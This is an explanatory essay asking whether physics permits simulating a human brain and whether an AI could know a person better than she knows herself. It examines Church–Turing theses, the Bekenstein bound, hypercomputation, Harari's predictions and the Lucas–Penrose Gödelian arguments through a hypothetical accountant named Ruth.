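# Whether the human mind can be simulated, and whether an AI could then know people better than they know themselves

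## What exactly is being claimed?

Philosophers and physicists have long argued over whether a computer could simulate a human mind. A newer claim is that if it could, a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) could model a particular person so well that it would know what she believes, what she wants and what she will do more accurately than she does. The two claims often appear together, and the second gets much of its support from the first. If no law of physics prevents the simulation of a mind, the argument goes, then knowing a person this well only requires better machines and more data. Whether that follows depends on what "simulate", "possible" and "know" mean, and each word has more than one meaning.

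Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The mind depends on the brain. Nothing changes in what a person thinks, wants or feels unless something changes in her brain.
2. The brain is a physical system. Its parts obey the same laws as everything else.
3. A computer can simulate any such system.
4. An AI could obtain a simulation of one given person.
5. Whoever has that simulation knows the person better than she knows herself.

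Premise 1 is part neuroscience and part philosophy, and physics alone cannot settle it. Premises 2 and 3 belong mainly to physics but also draw on the theory of computation. Premise 3 is a loose form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Premise 4 is about engineering, since someone has to measure a living brain, or gather enough data about a life, and then build a working simulation. Premise 5, the one people care about, is about knowledge and does not follow from the other four. Even if those were all true, it would still be an open question what the simulation's owner had learned from it, and how that compared with what the person already knew.

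Some parts of the argument are much older than others. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, Laplace imagined an intelligence that grasped every force in nature and the situation of every being at one instant. For it, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". He included human choices, since he held that even the freest will needs a motive to move it, but he thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made a more limited claim, that one digital computer with the right program and enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that jumps between a finite number of definite states. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned a thesis about computation into a claim about nature, that a universal computer can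 perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He argued that this claim has the same empirical standing as other principles of physics. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treated brain simulation as one route to machines of human intelligence. None of these works was about self-knowledge. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made it the subject by predicting that algorithms will know us better than we know ourselves.

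Chalmers's version covers much of the same ground as premises 1 to 4 in numbered steps. He claims first that the human brain is a machine, by which he means a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. His second step is that we will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long, which he defines as within centuries. His third is that if we emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level. He notes that someone who thinks nonphysical processes play a substantial part in steering the brain can deny the first step. He sees little evidence for dualism of that strong kind, but he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

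But his argument requires less than the one above. To show that machines of human-level intelligence will exist, a rough likeness of any brain is enough, because an emulation in his sense has to replicate only "approximate patterns of behavior". An argument about knowing one woman better than she knows herself requires *her* brain, or at least data about *her*, as well as the details in which she differs from other people.

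### What "simulate" and "possible" can mean

Ruth, a hypothetical woman, keeps the accounts at a shipping firm and has been wondering since the spring whether to leave. Somebody proposes to simulate her.

The proposal might be brain emulation, which means measuring the structure and state of Ruth's brain and then computing what each part does from one moment to the next. How close the copy must be depends on its purpose. Turing conceded that the nervous system is not a machine with definite, separate states, so a small error about one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He compared it to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what answer the analyser would type, he said, but it could give the right *sort* of answer. Asked for the value of pi, the computer might choose at random among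 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 coming up 55 per cent of the time. That is good enough to fool an interrogator, which was all Turing wanted, but not for premise 5, because a program could convincingly imitate an accountant who hesitates the way Ruth does without predicting whether Ruth herself will hand in her notice on Friday.

Even a simulation that is perfect by Deutsch's standard has a limit of this kind. He says a computer perfectly simulates a system when the two produce statistically indistinguishable outputs for matching inputs. If chance plays a part in how Ruth's brain works, a perfect simulation would give only the correct probability that she resigns by June, perhaps seven in ten, and nobody could make a better prediction.

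The proposal might instead be only to predict what Ruth will say or do from data about her, using a behavioural model rather than a copy of her brain. Her oldest friend has such a model, in a loose sense, and so does a shop that guesses what she will buy. A behavioural model needs no scanner, so it is much easier to build than an emulation, but premises 1 to 3 give it hardly any support. A system can obey simple laws and be easy to simulate even though its behaviour reveals almost nothing about how it works. Turing wrote a small program of this kind for the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. People are surely easier to predict, because they tend to answer similar questions in similar ways and they explain themselves. Still,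 the fact that Ruth's brain is physical doesn't tell us how much an observer can learn about her from her behaviour, so we have to find out by trying.

Or "simulate" might mean producing a conscious mind, a second Ruth who actually worries about the job. Whether a computation could do that depends on what minds are. Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it leads to, whatever material plays that role. The computational theory of mind adds that the role consists in processing information, as a program does. On these views, a sufficiently faithful emulation of Ruth would have a mind of its own. Chalmers argues similarly that a system duplicating both our outputs and our internal computational structure will duplicate consciousness too. He names the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block as opponents who hold that an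 emulation of the brain might have no mind at all. In his argument about intelligence, he sets this dispute aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Most of the present argument can set it aside too, because a simulation doesn't need to feel anything for us to learn from it whether Ruth will resign. The dispute matters again if we ask what resigning would feel like to her.

"Possible" also has several meanings. It can mean consistent with physical law, achievable with some technology, or achievable at a cost somebody would pay. Turing wrote that one digital computer can do the work of all the others "considerations of speed apart", but those considerations are most of what an engineer worries about. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) mentions two ways of getting from a brain to a machine, which are replacing the brain's parts over time and scanning it and loading the result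 into a computer. If a laboratory with a large budget and ten years managed the scan for a single volunteer, that would prove that some technology can do it, but we still wouldn't know whether Ruth's employer could afford a scan of Ruth.

Premises 2 and 3, if true, show only what is possible under physical law. A worry about what companies and governments will soon know about ordinary people depends on what is possible at a realistic cost. Much of the argument's persuasive power comes from treating these two kinds of possibility as the same. This can also mislead in the other direction, because a proof that nobody will ever scan a living brain would not affect cheap behavioural models.

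### What there is to know about Ruth

In this report, an AI knows a person better than she knows herself if it answers a stated question about her more accurately than she does, judged by a criterion independent of both. There are at least six kinds of such questions.

| What one may know | A question about Ruth | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Future behaviour | Will she have resigned by June? | Whether she has, in June |
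| Traits | Is she more cautious than most people? | Her conduct over years, and the judgement of people who have watched it |
| Causes of action | Is it the pay or the new manager that makes her want to go? | Changing one and leaving the other alone, which nobody can easily do to a life |
| What she knows | Does she understand what happens to her pension? | The pension rules, and her answers to questions about them |
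| What she wants | Does she want to leave, or does she want someone to ask her to stay? | Disputed: her words, her choices, or what she would want after informed reflection |
| What her experience is like | How does Sunday evening feel? | Perhaps nothing apart from her own report |

Suppose an observer has Ruth's calendar, messages and sleep records, along with the histories of ten thousand people in similar jobs. Ruth is sure that she will have left her job by June. The observer puts the chance at 15 per cent, because most people who rewrite their CVs but never send them stay. In June she is still there. One case proves little, but if the observer consistently predicts what people like Ruth will do more accurately than they do, it knows more than they do about their future behaviour.

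The observer may know much less than Ruth about causes. She is waiting for her daughter's exams to finish, has told no one, and knows that this is why she has not moved. The observer found a pattern that holds for people who rewrite their CVs, but that pattern doesn't include her reason. The observer may know more about whether she understands her pension. She thinks she understands the rules, but three questions would show that she has them wrong, and an observer with the documents could have guessed this. It is hard to say what it would mean to know more than Ruth about her Sunday evenings. Philosophers speak of privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that no outside observer has, and if Ruth has it anywhere, she has it here. Introspection may be less reliable than it feels, but without an independent criterion, we can't use the definition above to decide who knows more.

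Whether an observer knows Ruth better than she knows herself depends on her accuracy as well as the observer's. If she is a poor judge of her own future, a crude forecast can beat her without simulating her mind. And an excellent model might lose to a person who simply remembers what she decided last night.

A perfect brain emulation would not fill in the whole table by itself either. A New Atlantis post on brain simulation argued that even a completely accurate model of the brain would not necessarily bring an understanding of the mind, because understanding the low level of a layered system does not automatically mean understanding the high level. Someone could have a file recording every synapse in Ruth's brain and still be unable to tell from it whether she is cautious.

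### How strongly Harari puts it

Harari has claimed several times, with varying strength, that an AI could know people better than they know themselves. His boldest wording is in *Homo Deus*. *A Big History of the Future*, a review in the Sydney Review of Books, quotes the book as predicting that algorithms will "know us better than we know ourselves". The review describes these algorithms as highly intelligent but not conscious, so Harari's claim doesn't depend on whether a simulation would have a mind.

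In a conversation at Google, released as a podcast (Talks at Google, 2018), Harari's interviewer suggested that people still have privileged access to their own thoughts. Harari answered that this access now belongs to corporations like Google. A few sentences later he moved the date to "maybe in 5 years, 10 years, 20 years". He said the outsiders' access would be "More privileged than my access", and then added, "They will never be perfect." That concession doesn't weaken his claim, since outsiders don't have to be perfect to do better than Ruth. The change of date matters more, because it turns a statement about what companies can do into a forecast, and the earliest of his dates has already passed.

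At Davos two years later, Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, put the claim conditionally, telling his audience that with enough biology, computing power and data, "you can understand me better than I understand myself". He wrote this as an equation, B × C × D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to "hack humans". He expected at least some corporations and governments to have that ability soon. If "enough" means whatever amount would suffice, the claim is true by definition and gives no cause for alarm. It is a real prediction if "enough" means an amount that a company could collect in the next decade or two, but the equation gives no reason to believe that prediction.

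Harari relies on premises 1 and 2. He told the Google audience that science knows only deterministic and random processes, that free will is a myth, and that if humans were transcendent souls AI would not matter much. But the systems he describes don't emulate brains. They track searches, purchases and movements, and later blood pressure and brain activity, and infer the rest. His claim is therefore neither weakened by the difficulty of copying a brain nor supported by the physics of simulation. It depends on the data being sufficient, and Turing's small program shows why that needs evidence.

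The Davos speech also says the outsider would know people's personality types, political views, sexual preferences, mental weaknesses, and deepest fears and hopes. Most people already know several of these things about themselves. A government that discovers Ruth's politics doesn't know them better than she does, though it has invaded her privacy, which may be the more serious matter. The physicist Gleiser, in *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship*, restates Harari more cautiously, writing that such observers "may know more about you than you do" because we are often unaware of what is going on in us. Knowing *more* is an easier standard to meet than knowing *better*. Harari's medical example meets it, since sensors could find liver cancer long before the patient feels anything. But nobody thinks people have special authority about their livers, so finding the cancer is weak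 evidence that an outsider could know their hopes better than they do.

He also expects that algorithms might soon tell us where to work, which is Ruth's question. To advise her, a system would have to identify what she wants better than she can. Predicting what she will do better than she can would not be enough, because a system could correctly predict that she will stay even if she badly wants to leave.

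## Does any law of physics forbid simulating a brain?

Physicists know of no law that forbids simulating a brain. People who cite this fact usually want the stronger claim that a computer can simulate any physical system, which is premise 3 of the argument. Premise 3 is a conjecture with good evidence but no proof. People often believe it because they confuse it with a better-established thesis that has almost the same name.

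### What a clerk can calculate

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations by following rules. The mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing wanted to define exactly which calculations such a clerk could do with unlimited time and paper. Turing imagined a device, the Turing machine, that follows a fixed table of instructions to read and write symbols one at a time on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, and so can an ordinary laptop if it is given as much memory as it needs. The original Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything that an idealised clerk can.

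Turing argued for this from the clerk's limits. He assumed that the clerk can take in only so many symbols at a glance, changes at most one symbol in each simple step and has a finite number of relevant states of mind (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019, *The Church-Turing Thesis*). Given these limits, a Turing machine can copy the clerk's work step by step. But these are limits on people. The logician Robin Gandy, once Turing's student, pointed out that a machine might print any number of symbols at once, and Turing's argument doesn't cover such a machine.

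Ruth is one of these clerks whenever she adds up a column of figures, so the original thesis implies that a machine can reach the same total. That doesn't settle how her brain cells work as she adds, and they might work in a way that no Turing machine could reproduce. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examined the most prominent arguments from the original thesis to the conclusion that minds work by computation, and judged them unsound. Deutsch thought that a physical principle underlies the original thesis. Timpson, in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, disagrees, because finding out what people can calculate by rule is a different project from finding out what physical processes can do.

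### From clerks to physical systems

A claim about brains therefore needs a thesis about physics. Deutsch's 1985 principle of perfect simulation is one, but it covers only "finitely realizable" systems and machines "operating by finite means". In the same year, the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that no physical system has more computational power than a universal computer, so a universal computer can simulate any physical system. He thought this would hold if a finite region contains only a finite amount of information and if information travels at a finite speed. Without the first condition, a thimble could hold infinitely many digits, and a computer could never finish writing them down. Without the second, influences could reach the thimble instantly from any distance, and the computer would have to track the whole universe to predict what happens inside it.

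Gandy had already proved a theorem in 1980 about machines that meet similar conditions. He assumed that a device's parts have a minimum size, that no signal in it travels faster than light, that it moves in separate steps and that each state fixes the next. He proved that a Turing machine can calculate whatever such a device can. The proof is sound, but as *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions* (2026) notes, Gandy derives computability only after imposing those constraints. No signal in a brain travels faster than light, but a brain probably doesn't move in separate steps, since Turing denied that the nervous system does. If chance plays any part in a brain, one state does not fix the next either. So Gandy's theorem does not apply to brains as it stands.

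*Physical Computability Theses*, by Copeland and Shagrir, describes three theses of increasing strength. The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical *computing* system computes. The bold thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, computer or not, to any stated degree of accuracy. The super-bold thesis adds that a Turing machine can also answer every question about how the system behaves, including questions about its entire future. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends only a modest version, which isn't enough for the argument about Ruth unless we already know that her brain is a computer. The argument needs the bold thesis, at least for brains, but not the super-bold one.

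### The Bekenstein bound for a brain

Wolfram's condition about finite information is one that physicists can put a number on. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein, working on black holes, proposed a ceiling on how much information a region of a given size and energy can contain. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, write it as a limit on the number N of different memory states in a computer of diameter D and energy E. In units where the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ both equal one, ln N ≤ πED. If we put twice the radius R for the diameter, restore the constants and divide by ln 2 to get bits, the limit on the information I becomes:

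I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Suppose Ruth's brain is a ball with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimetres. Its energy is about 1.35 × 10^17 joules, by E = mc². The top of the fraction is then 5.7 × 10^16 joule-metres and the bottom is 2.2 × 10^−26 joule-metres, so the brain can contain at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

This number matters because it is finite. If Bekenstein was right, Ruth's brain cannot have infinitely many distinguishable states, and a computer with enough memory could in principle record which one it is in. That does not make it feasible. Storing 2.6 × 10^42 bits on 20-terabyte hard drives, at 0.7 kilograms each, would take drives with a total mass of nearly two thousand Earths.

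The bound is also a very loose ceiling. Borsten and Kim expect a memory to reach it if the memory is a black hole, but a brain is not a black hole. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) estimate that a brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles. Even at a thousand bits per particle, that comes to 10^29 bits, about 26 trillion times below the bound. A useful simulation might need far less again, but we can't work out how much less from either figure. A simulation also needs a rule for getting from one state to the next, and the bound, which only limits the number of states, doesn't supply one.

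### Continuous quantities

The equations of physics mostly use continuous quantities. In those equations, a voltage in Ruth's brain has infinitely many decimal places, and for almost every such number, no Turing machine can produce all the digits. Deutsch accepted that an ordinary digital computer therefore cannot *perfectly* simulate a continuous classical system. Piccinini (2011) argued that most physical processes, taken exactly, are not Turing-computable, because there are more possible voltages than there are inputs that anyone could write on a Turing machine's tape.

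Copeland and Shagrir accept the counting argument but reply that it refutes only a thesis about exact values. The bold thesis requires the voltage only to within a stated error, and a Turing machine can work with approximations as close as we like.

There is also a physical reason to settle for approximations when simulating a brain. Molecules at body temperature constantly jostle one another. If this jostling shifts the voltage across a cell's membrane by a tenth of a millivolt from moment to moment, the cell can't use the ninth decimal place of that voltage to carry a message, because the digit will change before anything can read it. A simulation that tracks the voltage somewhat more finely than the jostling, and adds random jostling of the right size, leaves out nothing the cell could have relied on. The simulation may still drift away from what Ruth's own brain does, because small differences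 can grow, but this is a problem for copying one person, not for simulating a brain.

A subtler worry is that approximate inputs are useful only if there is a computable way to get from them to approximately correct outputs. The logician Georg Kreisel wrote in 1967 that there was no evidence that quantum theory always predicts computable behaviour for systems with a computable description. Physicists still have no general guarantee that it does, but that doesn't show that any such system behaves uncomputably, and people looking for a counterexample have had to consider unusual cases.

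### Machines beyond Turing's

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical device that could compute something no Turing machine can. The usual example is the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

The most carefully developed proposal for a hypercomputer uses gravity. In Copeland and Shagrir's description, an observer writes down 0, for "never halts", and sends the program to a second computer, which runs it. If the program ever stops, the second computer sends back a signal and the observer changes the 0 to a 1. The observer and the second computer are in a curved spacetime where, after, say, one hour, the second computer's endless lifetime lies entirely in the observer's past. The observer then has the right answer either way. General relativity allows such spacetimes, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, around certain rotating black holes.

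If somebody could build it, the bold thesis would be false, and so would the modest one on many accounts of what computing is. Critics have objected that gravity would compress the signal so much that it might destroy the observer, and that an endless computation may need endless memory. The mathematician István Németi and his colleagues have proposed answers to both objections.

Borsten and Kim argue more generally that quantum effects defeat all such schemes. Their simplest case involves no black hole, only an observer who accelerates away and comes back. The observer ages less than a computer left at home, so the computer has more time to work. But quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat. If the observer can survive temperatures only up to T, the computer's time can exceed the observer's by at most a factor α, where, in natural units, ln α ≤ πTτ and τ is the time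 that passes for the observer. At room temperature, this limits ln α to about 10^14 per second of the observer's time. The factor can therefore be enormous but not infinite, and solving the halting problem this way would require an infinite one. Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several curved spacetimes, though parts of their argument depend on unproven ideas about quantum gravity.

Even if Borsten and Kim turned out to be wrong, it would make little difference to Ruth. A hypercomputer near a black hole would refute the thesis about *all* physical systems but leave brains as easy or hard to simulate as before. It would matter if nerve cells did something similar, as the physicist Roger Penrose has conjectured. Nature might also contain uncomputable processes that nobody can put to work, a possibility that Ord (2002), in *Hypercomputation*, separates from the claim that we could build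 a hypercomputer. It would be hard to confirm that a system has such powers, because any finite record of its answers matches some ordinary program, if only one that stores the answers in a list. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) mentions recent discussion of whether we could ever confirm this.

### The cost of quantum systems

Quantum mechanics raises a more practical problem, which is how long a simulation would take. Quantum theory uses two numbers to describe one particle with two possible states, and 2^n numbers to describe n such particles, one for each combination of their states. Fifty particles need about 10^15 numbers, and three hundred need about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

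An ordinary computer can still get the right answer. It does not have to store all those numbers, because it can work through the contributions one after another. Hardy notes in *Quantum gravity computers* that the memory required then grows only moderately with the size of the system, but the time in general grows exponentially. This slowness does not contradict the bold thesis, which is about what a Turing machine can compute given unlimited time. Borsten and Kim make the same point about quantum computers, which can compute exactly the functions that Turing machines can, though researchers suspect that they are much faster at some of them.

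The extended Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that an ordinary computer can imitate any reasonable computing device *efficiently*. This claim is in doubt. The best-known apparent counterexample is Peter Shor's method for finding the prime factors of large numbers on a quantum computer, which is much faster than the best known method for ordinary computers.

A quantum computer can also simulate quantum systems with fewer resources. It can represent n two-state particles with n quantum bits, because the combined state of the bits encodes the 2^n numbers without storing each one separately. When each particle interacts with only a few others, the number of steps also grows moderately with n. This avoids the exponential growth, but simulating all 10^26 particles in a brain would still take at least 10^26 quantum bits. Whether a brain simulation needs any quantum detail depends on how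 nerve cells work, and most models of them use only classical electricity and chemistry.

People easily mistake a slow simulation for an impossible one. When the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin published a paper on quantum systems that resist efficient simulation, news articles announced proof that we are not living in a computer simulation. Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, replied in his blog post *Because you asked* that nobody had falsified the idea that we live in a simulation, and that nobody could.

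### Claims that the universe cannot be simulated

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious argument in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They claim to show from mathematical logic that no algorithm could reproduce the universe. If that were right, premise 3 would be false as a claim about everything physical, though it might still hold for brains.

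Faizal and colleagues treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with a language, a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They add Alfred Tarski's result that such a system cannot define truth for its own language, and Gregory Chaitin's result that it can neither prove nor disprove statements above a certain level of complexity. They assert that some of the unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that physics must include something non-algorithmic and that, since every simulation is an algorithm, no simulation could be complete.

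The weak step in the argument is inferring limits on what a computer can run from limits on what can be proved. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short reply written as a personal project, illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down. Yet a cheap computer can run any finite pattern for as many steps as we like, because computing the next step doesn't require answering that question. Redden claims too much, though, when he cites the Church–Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown that a hypercomputer can be built, since that is the point in dispute.

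His main distinction is sound, though, and Copeland and Shagrir draw it too, using the solar system as an example. A computer might be able to predict where every planet will be at any given moment, to any accuracy, even if no computation can answer whether the planets will stay together *for ever*. That would refute the super-bold thesis but not the bold one. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, adds that no experiment could measure the undecidable properties physicists have found. For example, Faizal and colleagues cite the gap between the lowest energy levels of a quantum material, but the undecidability proof assumes an infinitely large sample. Ruth's brain is finite, and whoever simulates it will want to know what it does within a finite time.

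Even if quantum gravity contained something non-algorithmic, it would affect Ruth only if her brain depended on physics at that scale. Faizal and colleagues link quantum gravity to the brain by relying on Penrose's claim that human understanding goes beyond computation, so their argument can't independently support that claim.

In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza reached a similar conclusion, based on the resources a simulation would need. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post on the simulation-hypothesis blog Simulism, summarises his paper as arguing that a universe like ours cannot simulate another like it, and replies that the simulators might not live in a universe like ours. We don't need that reply for a brain, because its 1.5 kilograms of tissue are a tiny part of the universe that would have to supply the computer.

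Wolpert proves that there is no contradiction in a computer simulating the universe it belongs to, even though it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on. If a computer can simulate a universe, and that universe can contain a universal computer, then the universe can simulate itself. The proof uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which in effect lets a program work with a copy of its own code. But Wolpert assumes computers whose memory can grow without limit, and he doesn't ask whether our physics would allow one to be built. Simulating Ruth's brain is simpler because the computer can be outside her head, so it doesn't have to simulate itself.

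### How much "no law forbids it" is worth

In 1890 no known law forbade travelling faster than light, but special relativity, published in 1905, ruled it out. If no known law forbids something, that is some evidence that it is possible, but much weaker than a proof.

The physical Church–Turing thesis has more than this in its favour. In *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses*, Ziegler (2008) points to the wide variety of physical systems that scientists have simulated successfully. He also reports a suggestion that physics should adopt the thesis as an axiom, much as the second law of thermodynamics grew out of repeated failures to build a perpetual motion machine. Wolpert observes that nobody has proposed an experiment in which we would know the complete starting state of a closed system, measure it later, and find that no computer could have predicted the result. Still, he does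 not assume that our universe obeys the thesis, and Copeland and Shagrir call all three of their versions open empirical hypotheses.

I think the comparison with the second law is a little generous. A working perpetual motion machine would be easy to notice, but a violation of the physical thesis might look like any other failed prediction. Scientists would blame poor data or a computer that was too small.

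Landgrebe and Smith attack the argument about brains directly. They correctly call the physical thesis a conjecture, but their main objection is that a simulation needs a starting state and an equation for how that state changes, and that nobody can obtain either for a brain and the surroundings it constantly interacts with. They are materialists, and they explicitly do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them. So they reject premise 4, about actually getting a simulation of a person, but have found no physical law that contradicts premise 3.

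They also set a very high standard by requiring the quantum state of every particle. They believe a simulation must reproduce the functioning of the whole system, because even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs the brain. But intoxication shows only that *some* molecular changes matter. A brain also keeps working through countless small changes every second, so a simulation can presumably leave out a good deal.

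Borsten and Kim note that each theory of physics has its own physical Church–Turing thesis, and that some of these may be true while others are false. The serious doubts concern black holes, infinite systems and quantum gravity. Ruth's brain is warm, wet and finite. Physicists have tested their theories of matter extremely well under such conditions, and they routinely use computers to work out what those theories predict. The thesis is therefore much more likely to hold for brains than for the universe as a whole. To refute it for brains, someone would have to find a process in nerve tissue that affects what a person thinks or does, and that no computation can match even to within the tissue's own noise.

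## Do Gödel's theorem, quantum effects or consciousness put the mind beyond computation?

Roger Penrose believes that the brain contains a process no computation can match. He inferred this from a theorem of mathematical logic, and only then looked for where in the brain the process might happen. If he is right, premise 3 is false for brains, even if it holds for the rest of the universe.

### From Gödel's theorem to the mind

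Penrose's reasoning goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), who argued in *Minds, machines and Gödel* that no machine can be a complete model of a mind. His argument uses a sentence G that Gödel showed how to write for any formal system S that can handle arithmetic. In effect, G means "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because S can check proofs. That would amount to proving that G is false, so S would have contradicted itself. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

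Lucas used this as follows:

1. Somebody claims that a certain machine is an exact model of a mathematician's mind.
2. The machine has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so we can write it out as a formal system S. The arithmetical statements it produces as true are the theorems of S.
3. If S is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence G, which is true but which the machine can never produce.
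4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So she can do something the machine can't, and the machine is not an exact model of her mind.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom doesn't escape the argument, because it creates a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a rule for generating infinitely many Gödel sentences has another that the rule never generates. Lucas offered a method for refuting any machine that someone proposes as a model of the mind, but he did not claim that minds are better than machines at everything.

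### What the mathematician cannot check

Most of the objections concern step 4. Gödel proved only that G is true *if* S is consistent. The mathematician can see this, but the machine can prove it too, because the proof needs only ordinary arithmetic. To outdo the machine, she has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if she is S, she can't prove it either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas had published.

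Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, asks what we should expect if our reasoning were captured by a sound formal system, meaning one that proves only truths. We could not prove our own Gödel sentence. We could prove that if we are consistent, the sentence is true, but we could not prove that we are consistent. Nothing we know about mathematicians conflicts with this, so the theorem gives us no way to tell whether a mathematician is a machine.

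Step 4 seems convincing because mathematicians usually think of small systems. The standard axioms for whole numbers fit on a page, and someone who understands them has good reason to trust them. But a system that captured all of a mathematician's reasoning might be as complicated as her brain. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that she can't write down a system's Gödel sentence unless she understands the system in detail, so she might be a machine too complicated for her to understand that well. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. With their help she might well be able to write the sentence down, but she would still need a reason to believe it.

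In his review of Roger Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, Putnam (1995) says that Penrose considered programs simple enough to understand and programs too long to write down, but overlooked programs that we could write down and not understand. Putnam imagines that the program for an idealised mathematician's brain would fill a volume the size of the New York telephone book. The mathematician might recognise every rule of proof that the program generates as sound, but not understand the code well enough to know that it generates only sound rules.

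Or perhaps she isn't consistent. Lucas thought people's contradictions were "mistakes rather than set policies". In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine should accept every statement as true, and people don't. But a contradiction might lie so deep in someone's beliefs that she never reasons from it, and some logics don't allow everything to follow from a contradiction. Lucas also pointed out that a system's consistency can sometimes be proved from outside the system, as the logician Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary number theory. But such a proof depends on further assumptions, which might also be inconsistent, and it isn't clear how a person could check her own consistency from outside.

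The philosopher C. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This does not show that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that nobody could ever solve. His theorem doesn't settle which is true. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, agrees that the theorems alone don't show that the mind is more than a machine.

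Some critics of the argument also doubt the computational theory of mind. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, calls a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that opinion. He lists technical errors in Penrose's book, though he doesn't think they are enough to undermine its conclusions. His own doubts come from watching how mathematicians work. They use hunches, insight and rules of thumb, and check the proof afterwards, rather than listing the consequences of their axioms until the right theorem turns up. That is a good objection to modelling a mathematician as a machine that lists theorems, but it is much weaker against brain emulation. An emulation would compute what nerve cells do, and if nerve cells can produce a hunch, an accurate emulation of them should produce the same one.

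### Penrose's second attempt

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which most of its reviewers missed. Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to nine of them. Let F be a formal system that contains every method of proof available to human mathematicians. A mathematician who comes across F can reason like this:

1. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that she is F.
2. Her methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F together with the assumption "I am F".
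3. F′ therefore has a Gödel sentence that is true and that F′ cannot prove.
4. But she has just worked out that this sentence is true, using only her own methods and the supposition that she is F. F′ contains both of those, so F′ can prove the sentence after all.
5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F.

The advantage is that she no longer has to read a description of F as long as a telephone book, because she infers that F is sound from her confidence in her own methods.

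Chalmers thinks this version is free of the obvious flaws, but he finds a deeper one in that confidence. He adapts a result of the logician Löb to show that the confidence leads to a contradiction by itself. The argument applies to any reasoner who is certain that she never believes a contradiction, provided that she believes whatever she can establish, knows when she believes something, and draws simple consequences. It uses a sentence K that is equivalent to "I do not believe K". If she believed K, she would believe both that she doesn't believe it and that she does. Since she is certain that she never believes a contradiction, she concludes that she doesn't believe K. That is what K states, so she has established K and now believes it, which gives her the contradictory beliefs she had ruled out.

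This reasoning doesn't depend on her being a machine, and an angel with unlimited powers of insight would have the same problem. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and that we should give up the claim that we know our own reasoning is sound rather than the claim that a formal system could capture it.

Penrose answers by restricting the mathematician's claims to statements that a particular computation never stops. K is not, in general, a statement of that kind. He imagines a being that announces all the true statements of this kind and no false ones. Such a being can privately trust its own announcements without paradox.

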